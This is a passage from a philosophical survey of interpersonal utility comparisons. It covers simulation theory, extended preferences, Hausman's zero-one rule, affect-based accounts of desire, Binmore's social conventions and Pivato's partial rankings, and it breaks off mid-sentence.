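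In *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014), Rossi updated Goldman's account to fit the fuller theory of simulation that Goldman had published in 2006. Rossi concluded that simulation might let people compare utilities in a scientifically respectable way, but only if certain conditions hold. At a minimum, the person simulating must start from the right pretend states and keep their own preferences out. There must also be some reason, independent of the simulation, to believe that the same inputs produce feelings of roughly the same strength in different people.

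This last condition is the hardest to meet. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, Rossi argued against two defences of the assumption that people are alike in this respect, one based on inference to the best explanation and the other on innate similarity. His 2006 paper shows why an appeal to the best explanation is difficult. As Harsanyi argued, it is simpler to suppose that Ben and his double feel things equally strongly than that they secretly differ. But a theory that makes neither assumption explains their behaviour just as well and is simpler still.

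Rossi's argument is convincing if behaviour is the only thing we need to explain. But if the strength of a desire is a physical feature of the brain, there may be a fact about whether Ann's desire is stronger than Ben's, even if we can explain their behaviour without mentioning it. Goldman would still need evidence of likeness, but he could then look for it elsewhere.

### Davidson's route through interpretation

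The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that people already compare preferences when they make sense of each other's behaviour. To work out what Ben believes and wants from what he does, an interpreter has to assume that Ben is largely rational and, other things being equal, shares the interpreter's beliefs and values. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. On this view, the interpreter measures Ben's preferences against their own from the start and doesn't need a separate method to compare them.

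Ruth Weintraub replied in 1998 that interpretation only makes us assume "that agents' utilities straddle the same interval" (quoted in Gandjour). Even if we let both Ann's and Ben's utilities run from 0 to 1, that interval could represent ten times as much desire in Ben as in Ann. Rossi reached a similar conclusion in 2006. To explain why Ben chooses the concert over the cinema, we need to know which he prefers, and perhaps by how much relative to his other preferences, but not how any of his preferences compare with Ann's.

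Rossi (2011), in *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, tried to save part of Davidson's argument. A transcendental argument starts from something people can do and infers what must be true for them to do it. Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that such arguments show at most what people must believe, which could still be false. Rossi accepts that this defeats Davidson's original version, and defends a more modest one. According to Gandjour, Rossi holds that when we interpret other people, we rely on the belief that they would form the same preferences we would in the same circumstances. Rossi calls this the principle of similarity, and Gandjour takes it to cover the strength of preferences too. It closely resembles Harsanyi's similarity postulate, but Harsanyi defended his as the simplest hypothesis, whereas Rossi defends his as something interpreters can't do without.

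The modest argument concludes only that people can be justified in their beliefs about whose preference is stronger. It requires an "internal" account of justification, on which a belief is justified by something within the believer's own perspective. On that account, the friend may be justified in believing that Ann wants the ticket more even if the method is unreliable, so the result is weaker than the one Goldman wanted. Rossi also needs to explain why interpreters must have any beliefs about comparative strength, since he had argued in 2006 that interpretation doesn't require them.

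Gandjour objects that the principle of similarity covers only people in the same circumstances. When circumstances differ, he says, we can compare only ratios, such as how much Ann wants the concert relative to the cinema. This seems too pessimistic, because one shared circumstance is enough to connect two people's scales, as a day without water did for Alice and Bob. If the principle is justified, it gives us the equality that we had to assume in the thirst example.

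### The case for theory-theory

According to theory-theory, people understand one another by applying generalisations about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* therefore describes mindreading as "information-rich" on that view and information-poor on the simulation view. This suggests a test, since people who rely on information about psychology should make mistakes where it is missing or wrong, while ignorance of psychology should make no difference if people simulate.

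Nichols, Stich and colleagues, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, based such a test on a surprising result by the psychologist Ellen Langer. In 1975, she sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. Some buyers chose their ticket and others were given one. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted over four times as much as the others. Stich and Nichols described this experiment to students, who predicted no significant difference. Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris objected that the students probably imagined the wrong beliefs and desires, because they had heard about both groups at once and had waited only a minute or two, while Langer's buyers had waited days.

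Nichols and colleagues therefore ran a new version without the long delay. Thirty participants received tickets for a $30 lottery, and half could choose their ticket from three. After judging whether sentences were grammatical for about five minutes, the participants named a price for selling their ticket back. Other people then watched a video of someone going through this procedure, with or without a choice of ticket, and predicted the price that person would ask.

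| Average price | Ticket chosen | No choice |
|---|---|---|
| Langer's football pool | $8.67 | $1.96 |
| New lottery | $6.29 | $1.60 |
| Observers' predictions | $7.82 | $9.37 |
| Predictions of $15 or less | $4.62 | $3.47 |

Neither difference between the observers' predictions was statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues argue that a simulation can go wrong in only two ways: the observer's decision-making works differently from the other person's, or the observer starts from the wrong pretend states. The first explanation is unlikely because observers and ticket-holders came from the same population. The observers had also watched the whole procedure, and those interviewed afterwards remembered whether there had been a choice, which counts against the second. Theory-theory can easily explain the error by holding that everyday psychology contains nothing about this effect. Saxe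 (2005), in *Against Simulation*, makes the same point by comparing naive psychology with naive physics, which works well for falling apples but leads to systematic errors where it departs from how the world works.

The experiment is suggestive but not decisive. With the highest predictions removed, observers did expect a higher price after a choice, but by only $1.15, when the real difference was $4.69. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect because each group had fewer than forty people.

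Simulation theorists also reply that people may simulate but start from the wrong pretend states. They developed this reply for a similar finding about coffee mugs, that people who are about to receive a mug predict a lower selling price than they ask once they own it. The psychologist George Loewenstein and others have found many cases in which people's present situation distorts how they imagine another one. The reply supports Goldman's claim that people simulate, but it weakens his claim that they do so reliably. If people can't imagine how much they will value a mug in ten minutes, they may not do much better at imagining how much Ben values Mozart.

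The lottery result casts doubt on comparisons of desire on either theory. The price people ask for a ticket roughly measures how much they want to keep it, and the observers missed a nearly fourfold difference in that price.

### Hybrids, and Gordon's alternative

In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols treated simulation theory and theory-theory as mutually exclusive and as the only plausible candidates. By 2003 they had given simulation a supporting role in their own account, and in 2006 Goldman, on the simulation side, gave theorizing a supporting role in his. Even the lottery paper allows that people probably judge what others will find grammatical by checking what sounds right to themselves, and its observers predicted those judgements correctly 84% of the time.

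A hybrid account fits the ticket example well. The friend imagines Ben's disappointment, then remembers that Ben talks a lot about everything, and lowers the estimate of how disappointed he would be. But this correction is itself a judgement about how strongly Ben feels compared with other people who talk as he does, and the friend bases it on generalisations about people.

Robert Gordon, one of the founders of simulation theory, rejects the inference from one's own feelings to another person's. He thinks the friend should imagine *being Ben* at the concert, rather than being themselves in Ben's seat. He compares this to an actor becoming a character. While the friend is playing Ben, "I" refers to Ben, so the friend doesn't have to examine their own feelings and infer that Ben's are similar. This is closer to what Harsanyi asks of his observer, who has to take on Ben's tastes as well as his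 seat.

However, Gordon's approach makes it harder to compare the strengths of desires. After being Ben and then Ann in imagination, the friend still has to compare the two desires, and it is difficult to see how they could do this without noticing how strong each imagined state was, which is the introspection Gordon wants to avoid. Gordon's friend is less likely than Goldman's to project their own tastes onto Ben, but has no obvious common scale, as Goldman's friend does.

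Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, adds that the brain may begin by treating the world as the same for everyone. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and records only the changes. I treat a puddle in the path as a fact for both of us until your behaviour suggests that you haven't seen it. If the same goes for desires, the friend starts by assuming that the concert is equally attractive to Ann and Ben, and revises this when their behaviour doesn't fit. But no behaviour would reveal that Ben feels everything ten times as strongly, so the friend would never correct that mistake. Assuming equality saves effort, but it provides no evidence that people feel things equally strongly.

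### Comparison without simulation

If theory-theory is right, people can still compare desires, using generalisations such as "people who have gone without company want it more" or "people give up more for what they want more". Christian List (2003), in *Are interpersonal comparisons of utility indeterminate?*, argues that evidence alone never settles such comparisons, but that we can settle them if we assume a fixed connection between certain observable signs and utility. A theory of mind could supply such connections, and people could apply them without imagining being the other person.

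If theory-theory were correct, comparing desires would still require some assumption that people are alike. Goldman's friend assumes that the same inputs produce equally strong feelings in different minds, while a theorist assumes that the same signs indicate equally strong feelings in different people. Rossi pointed out in 2006 that both approaches rest on a principle that observation can't establish. So theory-theory would undermine the idea that imagination is what puts Ann and Ben on one scale, but it wouldn't answer the sceptic's main objection. It might make comparisons easier to improve, since people who learn about Langer's result could add it to their theory.

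Rossi also suggests that people may not compare the strength of their desires at all, even when they think they do. Adam and Eve may have settled on the chowder because it seemed the fair choice, and then described this as finding out who cared more. If so, simulation and theory-theory would both be explaining a comparison that never took place.

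## Objections to comparing lives by imagined preference

Suppose simulation works perfectly, so that the friend knows exactly what it is like to be Ann and to be Ben. The friend would then rather miss the concert as Ben than as Ann. This preference may reflect something about Ann and Ben, or only something about the friend. Harsanyi could treat it as a fact about Ann and Ben because he thought every well-informed observer would share it.

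### Causes and objects of preference

Harsanyi expected observers to agree once we described each life fully enough to include the causes of people's preferences. Broome (1993) replies in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* that this argument confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about.

He starts with a simple case. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort $c$ and excitement $e$ depend on their age $t$:

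$$U(c,e;t) = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1-\frac{t}{100}\right)\log e.$$

Comfort gets more weight as the person gets older. If $c$ is greater than $e$, $U$ also rises with age, but this doesn't mean that the person likes getting older. The formula uses age to explain the person's preferences between comfort and excitement, and it includes no preference about age itself. Dividing $U$by $t/100$ leaves the preferences between comfort and excitement at each age unchanged, but if $e$ is greater than 1, the result falls as the person gets older.

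The same mistake is harder to see when the preferences are about whole lives. In an example that Greaves and Lederman borrow from Broome, Olga is an academic and Neil is a banker. Suppose an academic's life contains 8 units of understanding and 3 of wealth, and a banker's life contains 2 of understanding and 9 of wealth. Olga and Neil have each been brought up to have tastes that suit their own life. Olga gives understanding a weight of 0.7 and wealth a weight of 0.3, and Neil does the opposite. Both know all of this, including how upbringing produces the weights.

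| | Academic's life | Banker's life |
|---|---|---|
| Olga's score | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Neil's score | 4.5 | 6.9 |

Olga knows that with Neil's upbringing she would have preferred the banker's life. But she didn't have his upbringing, and knowing about it doesn't change what she values. Adding a love of money to the description of the banker's life doesn't help either, because Olga doesn't much value being rich and loving it. So two observers can know all the causes of their preferences and still rank the lives differently.

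We can't compare two lives by scoring each with the weights of the person who lives it, because the scores come from different people's rankings. Suppose the academic's life gets 6.5 on Olga's weights and the banker's gets 6.9 on Neil's. We can double all of Olga's scores without changing any of her preferences, and the academic's life then has the higher score, 13 to 6.9. Harsanyi's function $V(A,R)$ has the same problem if it represents preferences. Even if the laws of psychology are the same for everyone, they give us a separate ranking for each set of causes.

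Harsanyi's best reply is that $V$ measures how satisfied people feel. Greaves and Lederman note that he sometimes writes as if he meant this, particularly in 1982. If $V$ does measure this, observers who disagree about $V$ disagree about a psychological fact. But the comparison then depends on amounts of felt satisfaction, and the observer's own preference between the lives is at most a sign of which amount is greater.

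Broome finds another argument for agreement mixed up with the one about causes. If I took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for Ben. The same is true for any other observer. Broome accepts this much. The argument's next premise is that one life is better for me than another exactly when I prefer it, and its conclusion is that all observers must have the same preferences.

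Broome rejects this assumption for extended preferences. If lives were better *because* I preferred them, my preference could make Ben better off than Ann, which is absurd. If people merely tend to prefer what is good for them, we can conclude at most that rational and well-informed observers agree. Even this is implausible, since Olga and Neil could both be rational and well informed and still value what they do. Broome suspects that people who expect agreement assume that only one thing, such as happiness, makes a life good.

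Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, is nonetheless sure that we can compare people's well-being. He treats the failure of Harsanyi's approach as a refutation of ordinalism, the view that information about well-being can come only from preferences, because ordinalism would then rule out comparisons that are plainly possible.

### Preferring to be someone else

Adler objects to the imagining itself, because some attributes that affect Ben's welfare may be ones the friend could not acquire without becoming a different person. Date of birth might be one. Suppose Ben was born in 1930 and his wartime childhood still affects how well his life goes. A friend born in 1990 can imagine having Ben's memories, but it is doubtful that the friend could have been born sixty years earlier and still been the same person. If not, the friend can't put themselves fully in Ben's position.

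Greaves and Lederman think that preferences about being someone else make sense anyway, because people already have beliefs of a similar kind. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar in a supermarket, knowing that somebody was making a mess. He straightened the torn sack in his trolley only when he realised that *he himself* was making it. In an example by David Lewis, a madman named Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. He might even know that Heimson isn't Hume, but be wrong about which of them he is.

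If people can have beliefs about which person they are, they can have preferences about it too. Makena only has to rank being the person in Makena's position against being the person in Laurence's, which doesn't require her to think that Makena could have been Laurence. She can do this while knowing who she is, since people can prefer things they know to be false, as Arrow's sick person does.

This is a good defence of extended preferences, but it only partly answers Adler. It shows that the friend can prefer being Ben to being Ann, but not that the friend can imagine being Ben well enough for the preference to be informed.

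A coherent preference may also be of the wrong kind. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, the summary of Hausman's 1995 essay, gives the example of preferring to be Jill rather than Ira because Jill's life is nobler, whatever it is like for her. We could count only self-interested preferences, as Greaves and Lederman do. But if the friend prefers Ira's life because Ira seems better off, the preference results from a comparison the friend has already made. It may still be good evidence that Ira is better off, if the friend is a good judge, but it can't be what *makes* Ira better off, as a preference-satisfaction theory requires.

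### The trilemma for preference-satisfaction theories

Greaves and Lederman's main objection is that even coherent, self-interested extended preferences can't provide the comparisons such a theory needs. Under the theory, Ben's own preferences determine which of his possible lives is better for him. This creates a problem if other observers violate Harsanyi's principle of acceptance by ranking those lives differently than he does.

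Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer situation $w$ to situation $z$ for themselves. But everyone, including Ann and Ben, would rather be Ann in $z$ than Ben in $w$, and would rather be Ben in $z$ than Ann in $w$. If we respect each person's preferences about their own life, and also respect any preference that everyone shares, we get

$$(w,\text{Ann}) \succ (z,\text{Ann}) \succ (w,\text{Ben}) \succ (z,\text{Ben}) \succ (w,\text{Ann}),$$

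where $\succ$ means "is better than". Ann in $w$ is then better off than herself, which is impossible. Each person's own ranking is consistent, but Ann would rather be Ben in $z$ than Ben in $w$, which is the opposite of what Ben prefers. The principle of acceptance would prevent this.

Harsanyi held that observers who imagine being someone else should follow that person's preferences, because a person's interests depend on their own preferences. Greaves and Lederman reply that Quinn can fully respect Petra's right to order meat and still prefer, for his own part, being Petra with fish to being Petra with meat. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued in 1968 that an observer has to become the other person in imagination, and so must have the same utility as that person. But two people can imagine exactly the same thing and react to it differently. Olga may understand perfectly what a banker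 wants and still prefer that, if she had a banker's desires, she be an academic and those desires be frustrated.

Defenders of extended preferences must therefore decide what to require of a rational, well-informed observer. Greaves and Lederman argue that each of the three options has an unacceptable result.

- **Consistent preferences and knowledge of ordinary facts.** Olga can meet this requirement and still violate acceptance. The resulting theory can therefore conflict with people's preferences about their own lives, which a preference-satisfaction theory is supposed to respect.
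- **Preferences that never go against the facts about who is better off.** If one life is at least as good as another, every rational observer must then rank it at least as high. This secures acceptance. But whenever two rational observers have opposite preferences between two lives, neither life can be better than the other, and they can't be equally good either. If observers still disagree widely, very few lives will be comparable.
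- **Preferences that match those facts exactly.** All rational observers now agree, so the problem of incomparability disappears. But what Robert would prefer if he were rational now depends on what Sarah would prefer if she were, even if he has no concern for her. His idealised preferences may also be far from anything he actually values. Worse, the explanation goes in a circle, because one life is better than another if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

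Accepting some incomparability is probably the defender's best option. Broome doubts that there is any fact about whether an academic's life is better than a financial adviser's, and we could accept that Olga's and Neil's lives are incomparable too. But the incomparability extends beyond close cases. If a single rational person in a whole country thinks education is bad, then one person's life with more education no longer counts as better than another person's otherwise identical life with less. The same is true of health and pleasure.

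### Combining preferences that differ

Perhaps a few eccentric observers shouldn't be able to block a comparison. To prevent this, we could combine everyone's extended preferences into one ranking, much as an election combines votes. Greaves and Lederman show in *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016) that this leads to a problem like the one Arrow discovered for voting.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. Arrow proved that such a rule must make one person a dictator if it respects unanimous preferences and satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

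Some of Arrow's conditions are too strong for extended preferences. We don't need to be able to compare every pair of lives, and a rule can ignore irrational rankings. But Greaves and Lederman prove a similar result, the Spinelessness Theorem, from weaker conditions. They assume that "better than" is transitive, that the rule respects unanimity and treats people alike, and that people could have sufficiently varied preferences. If the rule also satisfies independence, every person has a veto over every pair of lives in a large set. The rule can't rank one life in a pair above the other if even one person strictly prefers the other.

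Using utility numbers doesn't help as long as we keep independence. Each observer's numbers have an arbitrary zero and unit, so from the numbers for two lives alone we can learn only which life the observer prefers. Similarity in people's actual preferences doesn't help either, because the rule must also give sensible results for the preferences they could have had. Greaves and Lederman therefore recommend giving up independence.

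The Kemeny–Young rule shows what this would involve. It chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the observers' rankings, counted pair by pair. Suppose nine observers rank three lives:

| Observers | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nurse | Academic | Banker |
| 3 | Academic | Banker | Nurse |
| 2 | Banker | Nurse | Academic |

The ranking that puts the nurse's life first, the academic's second and the banker's third has 10 disagreements with the observers. Every other ranking has at least 12, so the nurse's life comes out better than the banker's. Yet five of the nine observers prefer the banker's life to the nurse's. If we removed the academic's life from the list, the banker's would come out better than the nurse's.

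It is strange that whether a nurse is better off than a banker should depend on how people rank the life of an academic. Independence is the condition that rules this out, and Greaves and Lederman answer that they know of no positive argument for it in this setting. People defend it in elections because rules that violate it may reward dishonest voting. That reason does not apply here because nobody is voting, but it is still hard to believe that a comparison of two people's welfare depends on a third life. Greaves and Lederman also admit that they have no finished rule. Kemeny–Young uses only rankings, and they want a version that uses utilities so that it can compare gains as well as levels.

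They are less hopeful about the Borda rule, which gives each life points for its position in each observer's ranking and totals them. If positions in rankings are enough to settle how well off people are, we might as well use the positions in Ann's and Ben's ordinary rankings instead of asking anybody to imagine being them.

### Hausman and the zero-one rule

Hausman argued in 1995 that preference-satisfaction theorists are committed to comparing people by their positions in their own preference rankings. He took literally the economists' doctrine that utility merely represents preference. On this view, utility marks a place in a person's ranking and isn't a good that people have in different amounts. Saying that Ann's preferences are better satisfied than Ben's means that she is higher in her ranking than he is in his.

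If we know only the order of each person's preferences, we can rarely say whose are better satisfied. According to *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, which an AI model wrote and Hausman judged accurate, we can compare people only by whether they are at the top of their ranking, at the bottom or somewhere in between. We could try counting the options above and below each person's situation, but how we divide the world into options is arbitrary, and once we include gambles, there are infinitely many both above and below.

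Cardinal utilities allow more comparisons, provided they have a highest and a lowest value. Hausman thinks there is then exactly one correct method, the zero-one rule. It sets the bottom of everyone's ranking at 0 and the top at 1. Someone with utility $u$ has their preferences satisfied to the degree

$$s = \frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}.$$

If we multiply all of Ben's numbers by 10, $s$ stays the same, so the rule solves the problem of the arbitrary unit without any imagined exchange of lives. The top and bottom are the best and worst things a person has ever conceived of, rather than the best and worst options on offer. If we used the options on offer, the concert would be worth the same to Ann and Ben, since each would go from 0 to 1.

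Others had defended the rule as a way of treating everyone fairly, but Hausman's argument doesn't depend on fairness. He argues that if Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has their preferences satisfied to any extent, so someone who says that Jill is worse off than Ira must be measuring something other than preference satisfaction. This also gives Hausman a reason to reject rival methods, such as adjusting everyone's utilities to have the same average and spread. Greaves and Lederman point out that without such a reason, choosing any one of these methods would be arbitrary.

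The results are hard to accept. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo live in equally good circumstances and would make the same choices among the gambles all three have thought of. We can then assign the same numbers to the outcomes they have all considered. But Ben has also imagined a bliss that has never occurred to the others, and Cleo has imagined a uniquely horrible torture.

| | Worst imagined | Actual life | Best imagined | Degree satisfied | Value of a gain of 1 |
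|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Cleo | −20 | 6 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

By the zero-one rule, Ben is by far the worst off and Cleo by far the best off, although they differ only in what they can imagine. Maximin would therefore give Ben priority. If a concert ticket would raise each person's own number by 1, a utilitarian would give it to Ann because she has the narrowest imagination. Neither reason concerns how much anyone would enjoy the concert. A comment below the summary adds that, under the rule, taking a bacterium from its worst state to its best would do as much good as doing the same for a human. That follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally, but the same problem arises for any animal with very simple preferences.

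Hausman accepts that the zero-one rule makes people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off and people who are good at imagining misery come out better off, but he blames the theory of welfare rather than the rule. He argues that morality requires comparisons between people, and that if welfare is preference satisfaction, the zero-one rule is the only way to make them. Since the rule's results are morally unacceptable, he concludes that welfare is not preference satisfaction. He thinks the same conclusion holds, though less obviously, for theories that count only informed and rational preferences. Everyday comparisons between people don't count against his view, because he sees little reason to think that they are comparisons of preference satisfaction.

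In a 1996 critical note on *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, Weintraub denies that Hausman has shown the zero-one rule to be the only possible method. She also argues that if we must reject any theory of welfare that doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons, we may have to reject other plausible theories. Switching to hedonism may therefore not solve the problem, since we would still have to find acceptable ways to compare pleasures.

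The most promising reply to Hausman is that there is more to a preference than its position in a ranking. Greaves and Lederman suggest that there may be basic facts about how strongly people desire things, and that these may be comparable between people. After all, we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If desires have strengths of this kind, Ira and Jill could both be at the bottom of their rankings, but Jill would be more frustrated if her desires were much stronger. Greaves and Lederman acknowledge that the idea needs a good deal of work, but it would give the friend something to discover by imagining being Ann and Ben, because Ann's desire for the ticket would be stronger or weaker than Ben's whether or not anybody imagined being either of them.

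## Comparisons that do not depend on imagining being someone else

If Ann's desire for the ticket is stronger than Ben's whether or not anybody imagines being them, something about Ann and Ben must make it stronger. Their choices can't, because Ben would choose the same things if all his desires were ten times as strong. The philosopher J. R. G. Williams, in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, proposes that feelings make the difference, because how pleasant or unpleasant people find things helps determine how strongly they desire them. So if pleasantness is comparable between people, desires are too.

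### Feeling as a measure of desire

Williams tests theories of desire on two men with almost identical lives. Gloomy Bob hates nearly everything but hates running a little less than the rest. Cheerful Bob loves nearly everything, and running most of all. Suppose gloomy Bob's desires for running, walking and television have strengths of −2, −4 and −5, and cheerful Bob's have strengths of 8, 6 and 5. Cheerful Bob's numbers are all higher by 10, so the two men make the same choices, even among gambles. Each has always been this way, so neither will report that life has got better or worse. Yet if different people's desires can be compared at all, cheerful Bob's desire to run is stronger.

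On Williams's theory, people have whatever beliefs and desires would make them most rational, given their evidence and how they are disposed to act. This alone doesn't distinguish the two men. Adding that some desires are unreasonable, such as wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake, doesn't help, because both Bobs have the same reasons to value a run and we would have to conclude that they want it equally. Williams therefore adds a rule about feelings. If someone's belief that something is so comes with pleasure or displeasure, their desire for that thing ought to have the same sign and strength as the feeling. Suppose cheerful Bob feels a pleasure of 8 at the thought that he is out running. A desire of −2 would make him irrational, so his desire must be 8.

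The rule requires feelings and desires to match, but when they don't, it leaves open which should change. Someone who enjoys other people's suffering should stop enjoying it rather than start wanting it. Williams also describes Sally, who devotes much of her life to fighting climate change but gets far angrier when somebody pushes in front of her in a queue. He explains this partly by her anger being a more agitated feeling, and partly by her being somewhat irrational. A friend who judged Sally's desires by her feelings on one afternoon would get them badly wrong.

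The theory also requires that pleasantness be comparable between people. Following the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, Williams places these feelings on two scales, one from unpleasant to pleasant and one from calm to highly activated, and he assumes that everyone has the same scales. Anyone who suspects that Ben feels everything ten times as strongly as Ann will reject this assumption. Still, Williams has reduced two problems to one, since hedonists already had to compare pleasures. If Barrett is right that these feelings are sensations of the body's inner state, such as heart rate and hormone levels, researchers can look for evidence beyond people's choices.

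On this view, imagination may help the friend find out how strongly Ann feels, but it doesn't put her desire on the same scale as Ben's. A friend who learned the strength of her feeling in some other way could make the same comparison.

### Caring about someone without becoming them

Adler keeps Harsanyi's observer but replaces empathy with sympathy. To judge Ann's evening, the spectator cares about her without reservation and asks which outcome to prefer for her sake, rather than imagining being her. Somebody born in 1990 can do this for somebody born in 1930, because we can care about people we could never have been. The spectator may consider everything about Ben, including his tastes, but doesn't have to treat his preferences as decisive. The spectator's preferences among gambles then supply a scale, as they do for Harsanyi.

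Caring about one person at a time also keeps the spectator's concern for everyone else out of the comparison. Suppose five people have incomes between $20,000 and $100,000. Somebody who cared about all five equally might not mind which of them they were, since the society would be the same. But the person with $20,000 is worse off, other things being equal, and someone who cared about that person in particular would see this. Gandjour objects that Harsanyi wanted his observer to be impartial, which is true of the observer's final judgement about society. But the observer has to rank the five lives before averaging them, and the average would be useless if the observer were indifferent between them.

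Spectators who care equally about Ann and Ben may still rank their lives differently. Adler accepts this and bases comparisons on many spectators instead of one. The most cautious way to combine their rankings is to count one life as better only if every spectator agrees. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, considers a jury that follows this rule and warns that majority verdicts can form a cycle. For example, of the nine observers who ranked the lives of a nurse, an academic and a banker, six put the nurse above the academic, seven put the academic above the banker, and five put the banker above the nurse. Requiring unanimity avoids the cycle but again lets one eccentric spectator block a comparison.

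Gandjour thinks Adler faces a dilemma. If spectators always follow people's own preferences, sympathy gives the same results as empathy. If they may overrule those preferences, like a parent who makes a child eat spinach, Adler needs a theory of when this is justified. That demand is fair, because caring about Ben doesn't tell a spectator what is good for him. The claim that sympathy would add nothing is less convincing. Sympathy and empathy would give the same ranking of Ben's possible lives, but his preferences don't determine how any of those lives compares with Ann's.

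Gandjour also worries about bias. A physical limitation may seem less serious in someone from an earlier century, when medicine could do less, so a spectator who ignores when a person lived may misjudge how badly off they were. But Adler allows spectators to consider such facts, so this is an objection to careless spectators rather than to sympathy. Under the unanimity rule, a biased spectator could prevent a correct comparison but couldn't produce a wrong one unless everyone else shared the bias. A more serious problem is that Adler still uses von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers, so Sen and Weymark's doubts about whether these measure welfare also apply to him.

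A sympathetic spectator who wants to know how much Ben would enjoy the Mozart still has to find out what Ben is like, and one way is to imagine the evening from Ben's point of view. But on Adler's view, a spectator who already has this information doesn't need to imagine the evening.

### An exchange rate that a society settles

Williams and Adler both try to explain how a comparison between Ann and Ben could be correct. Ken Binmore instead asks how people come to agree on one. He thinks that different people's units of utility acquire an exchange rate because people need one to settle on fair bargains. His 2009 essay opens with Jeremy Bentham's complaint that we might as well try to add "20 apples to 20 pears" as add one person's happiness to another's, but apples and pears have an exchange rate wherever people trade them.

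*The evolution of fairness norms* (Seabright, 2006) explains how this fits into the theory in Binmore's *Natural Justice*. A society can settle into many stable arrangements, and different people prefer different ones. If you and I share a car, we both want it registered, but each of us would rather have it in our own name. Binmore holds that moral rules evolved to select one arrangement. People apply these rules by asking what they would agree to if they didn't know who they would be. To answer, they need what Binmore calls empathetic preferences. They have to imagine being in another person's situation with that person's preferences, as Harsanyi's observer does.

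Harsanyi expected observers to agree because the same psychological laws hold for everyone. Binmore instead relies on social evolution, in which people learn from those around them how to weigh one person's gains against another's, and the ways of weighing that help them reach agreements tend to survive. He thinks the general form of moral reasoning is biological and its content is cultural. Seabright compares this to language, where people may inherit a general instinct but not a particular language such as French.

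The exchange rate can greatly affect which division counts as fair. Suppose Ann and Ben share a season ticket for 12 concerts and agree that a fair division gives them equal gains. Each concert is worth 3 on Ann's scale and 1 on Ben's. If their society counts one of Ben's units as three of Ann's, they get six concerts each. If it counts one of Ben's units as one of Ann's, Ann gets three concerts and Ben gets nine, so each gains 9. On Binmore's view, neither rate is more accurate, and people will find the division fair if it fits the rate they have learned.

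If such a rate is only a convention, we can call it unjust by our own standards, but we can't say that it misstates anyone's welfare. Seabright notes that disgruntled hunter-gatherers could walk away from an arrangement but slaves could not, which may help explain why many later societies were so unequal. A slave-owning society might settle on a rate that gives almost no weight to what slaves suffer, and that rate might keep the arrangement stable. We would still want to say that it understates how badly off the slaves are.

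Seabright's own criticism is about how the moral rules evolved. Binmore assumes that people care only about themselves and their relatives, and cooperate with others because they fear punishment. This requires people to watch each other closely. But if hunter-gatherers interacted so closely, Seabright argues, they could have bargained face to face, and anyone who put fairness ahead of their own interests would have done worse. If they were often out of sight, a sense of fairness could have helped them coordinate, but selfish people would also have had many chances to cheat, such as by hiding honey they found alone in the forest. Seabright concludes that people must also have evolved a real tendency to repay kindness and punish cheating.

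On Seabright's account, imagining what others want is useful because it helps people judge those wants correctly, whereas agreeing on an exchange rate would be useful even if the rate measured nothing. If you fed me when I was hungry, my help will do you the most good when you are hungry, and I have to put myself in your position to know when that is. But this mainly requires me to know when you want food, not whether you want it more than somebody else does. Seabright also thinks that Binmore underestimates how much people argue about the moral rules of their own society. If they argue about exchange rates as well, there may be no single convention to consult.

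### Leaving some lives unranked

Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer without knowing exactly how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. Pivato builds a theory on cases like this. If Zara and her family are comfortable, healthy and safe, while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, then Zara is better off on any theory of welfare. If the two families live in similar conditions, it may be impossible to say who is better off. Pivato therefore allows some pairs of lives to go unranked.

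We can sometimes make a decision despite these gaps. In the earlier choice between X and Y, moving from X to Y means Ann loses 3 of her units and Ben gains 2 of his. The total is therefore higher in Y if one of Ben's units is worth more than 1.5 of Ann's. The friend's judgements implied a rate of exactly 2, but a friend who knew only that the rate was between 1.6 and 5 would also choose Y. If the rate could be anywhere between 1 and 5, a utilitarian could not rank X and Y.

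In one of Pivato's models, comparisons become less precise as people become less alike. Everyone's scale has the same zero, perhaps the value of permanent unconsciousness, but the units may differ. Let $d$ be the psychological distance between Ann and Ben, and let $c$ be a number greater than 1. If both of their utilities are positive, Ben is better off than Ann when

$$c^{d}\,u_{Ann} < u_{Ben}.$$

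With $c=2$ and $d=1$, Ben at 7 is better off than Ann at 3, because 7 is more than twice 3. Ben at 5 and Ann at 3 are unranked. If the distance between them were 2, one number would have to be more than four times the other to rank them. The model is neat, but applying it would require a way to measure psychological distance and a reason to choose one value of $c$.

It is tempting to fill in the ranking with a list of goods such as health and education, and to say that anyone who has more of everything on the list is better off. Pivato explains why this fails, using a result by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu. Let $h$ be a life with 2 units of health and 1 of education, and $e$ a life with 1 of health and 2 of education. Ann prefers $h$ and Ben prefers $e$. Let $h^{+}$ and $e^{+}$ be the same lives with slightly more of both goods, but not enough to change Ann's or Ben's mind. Then

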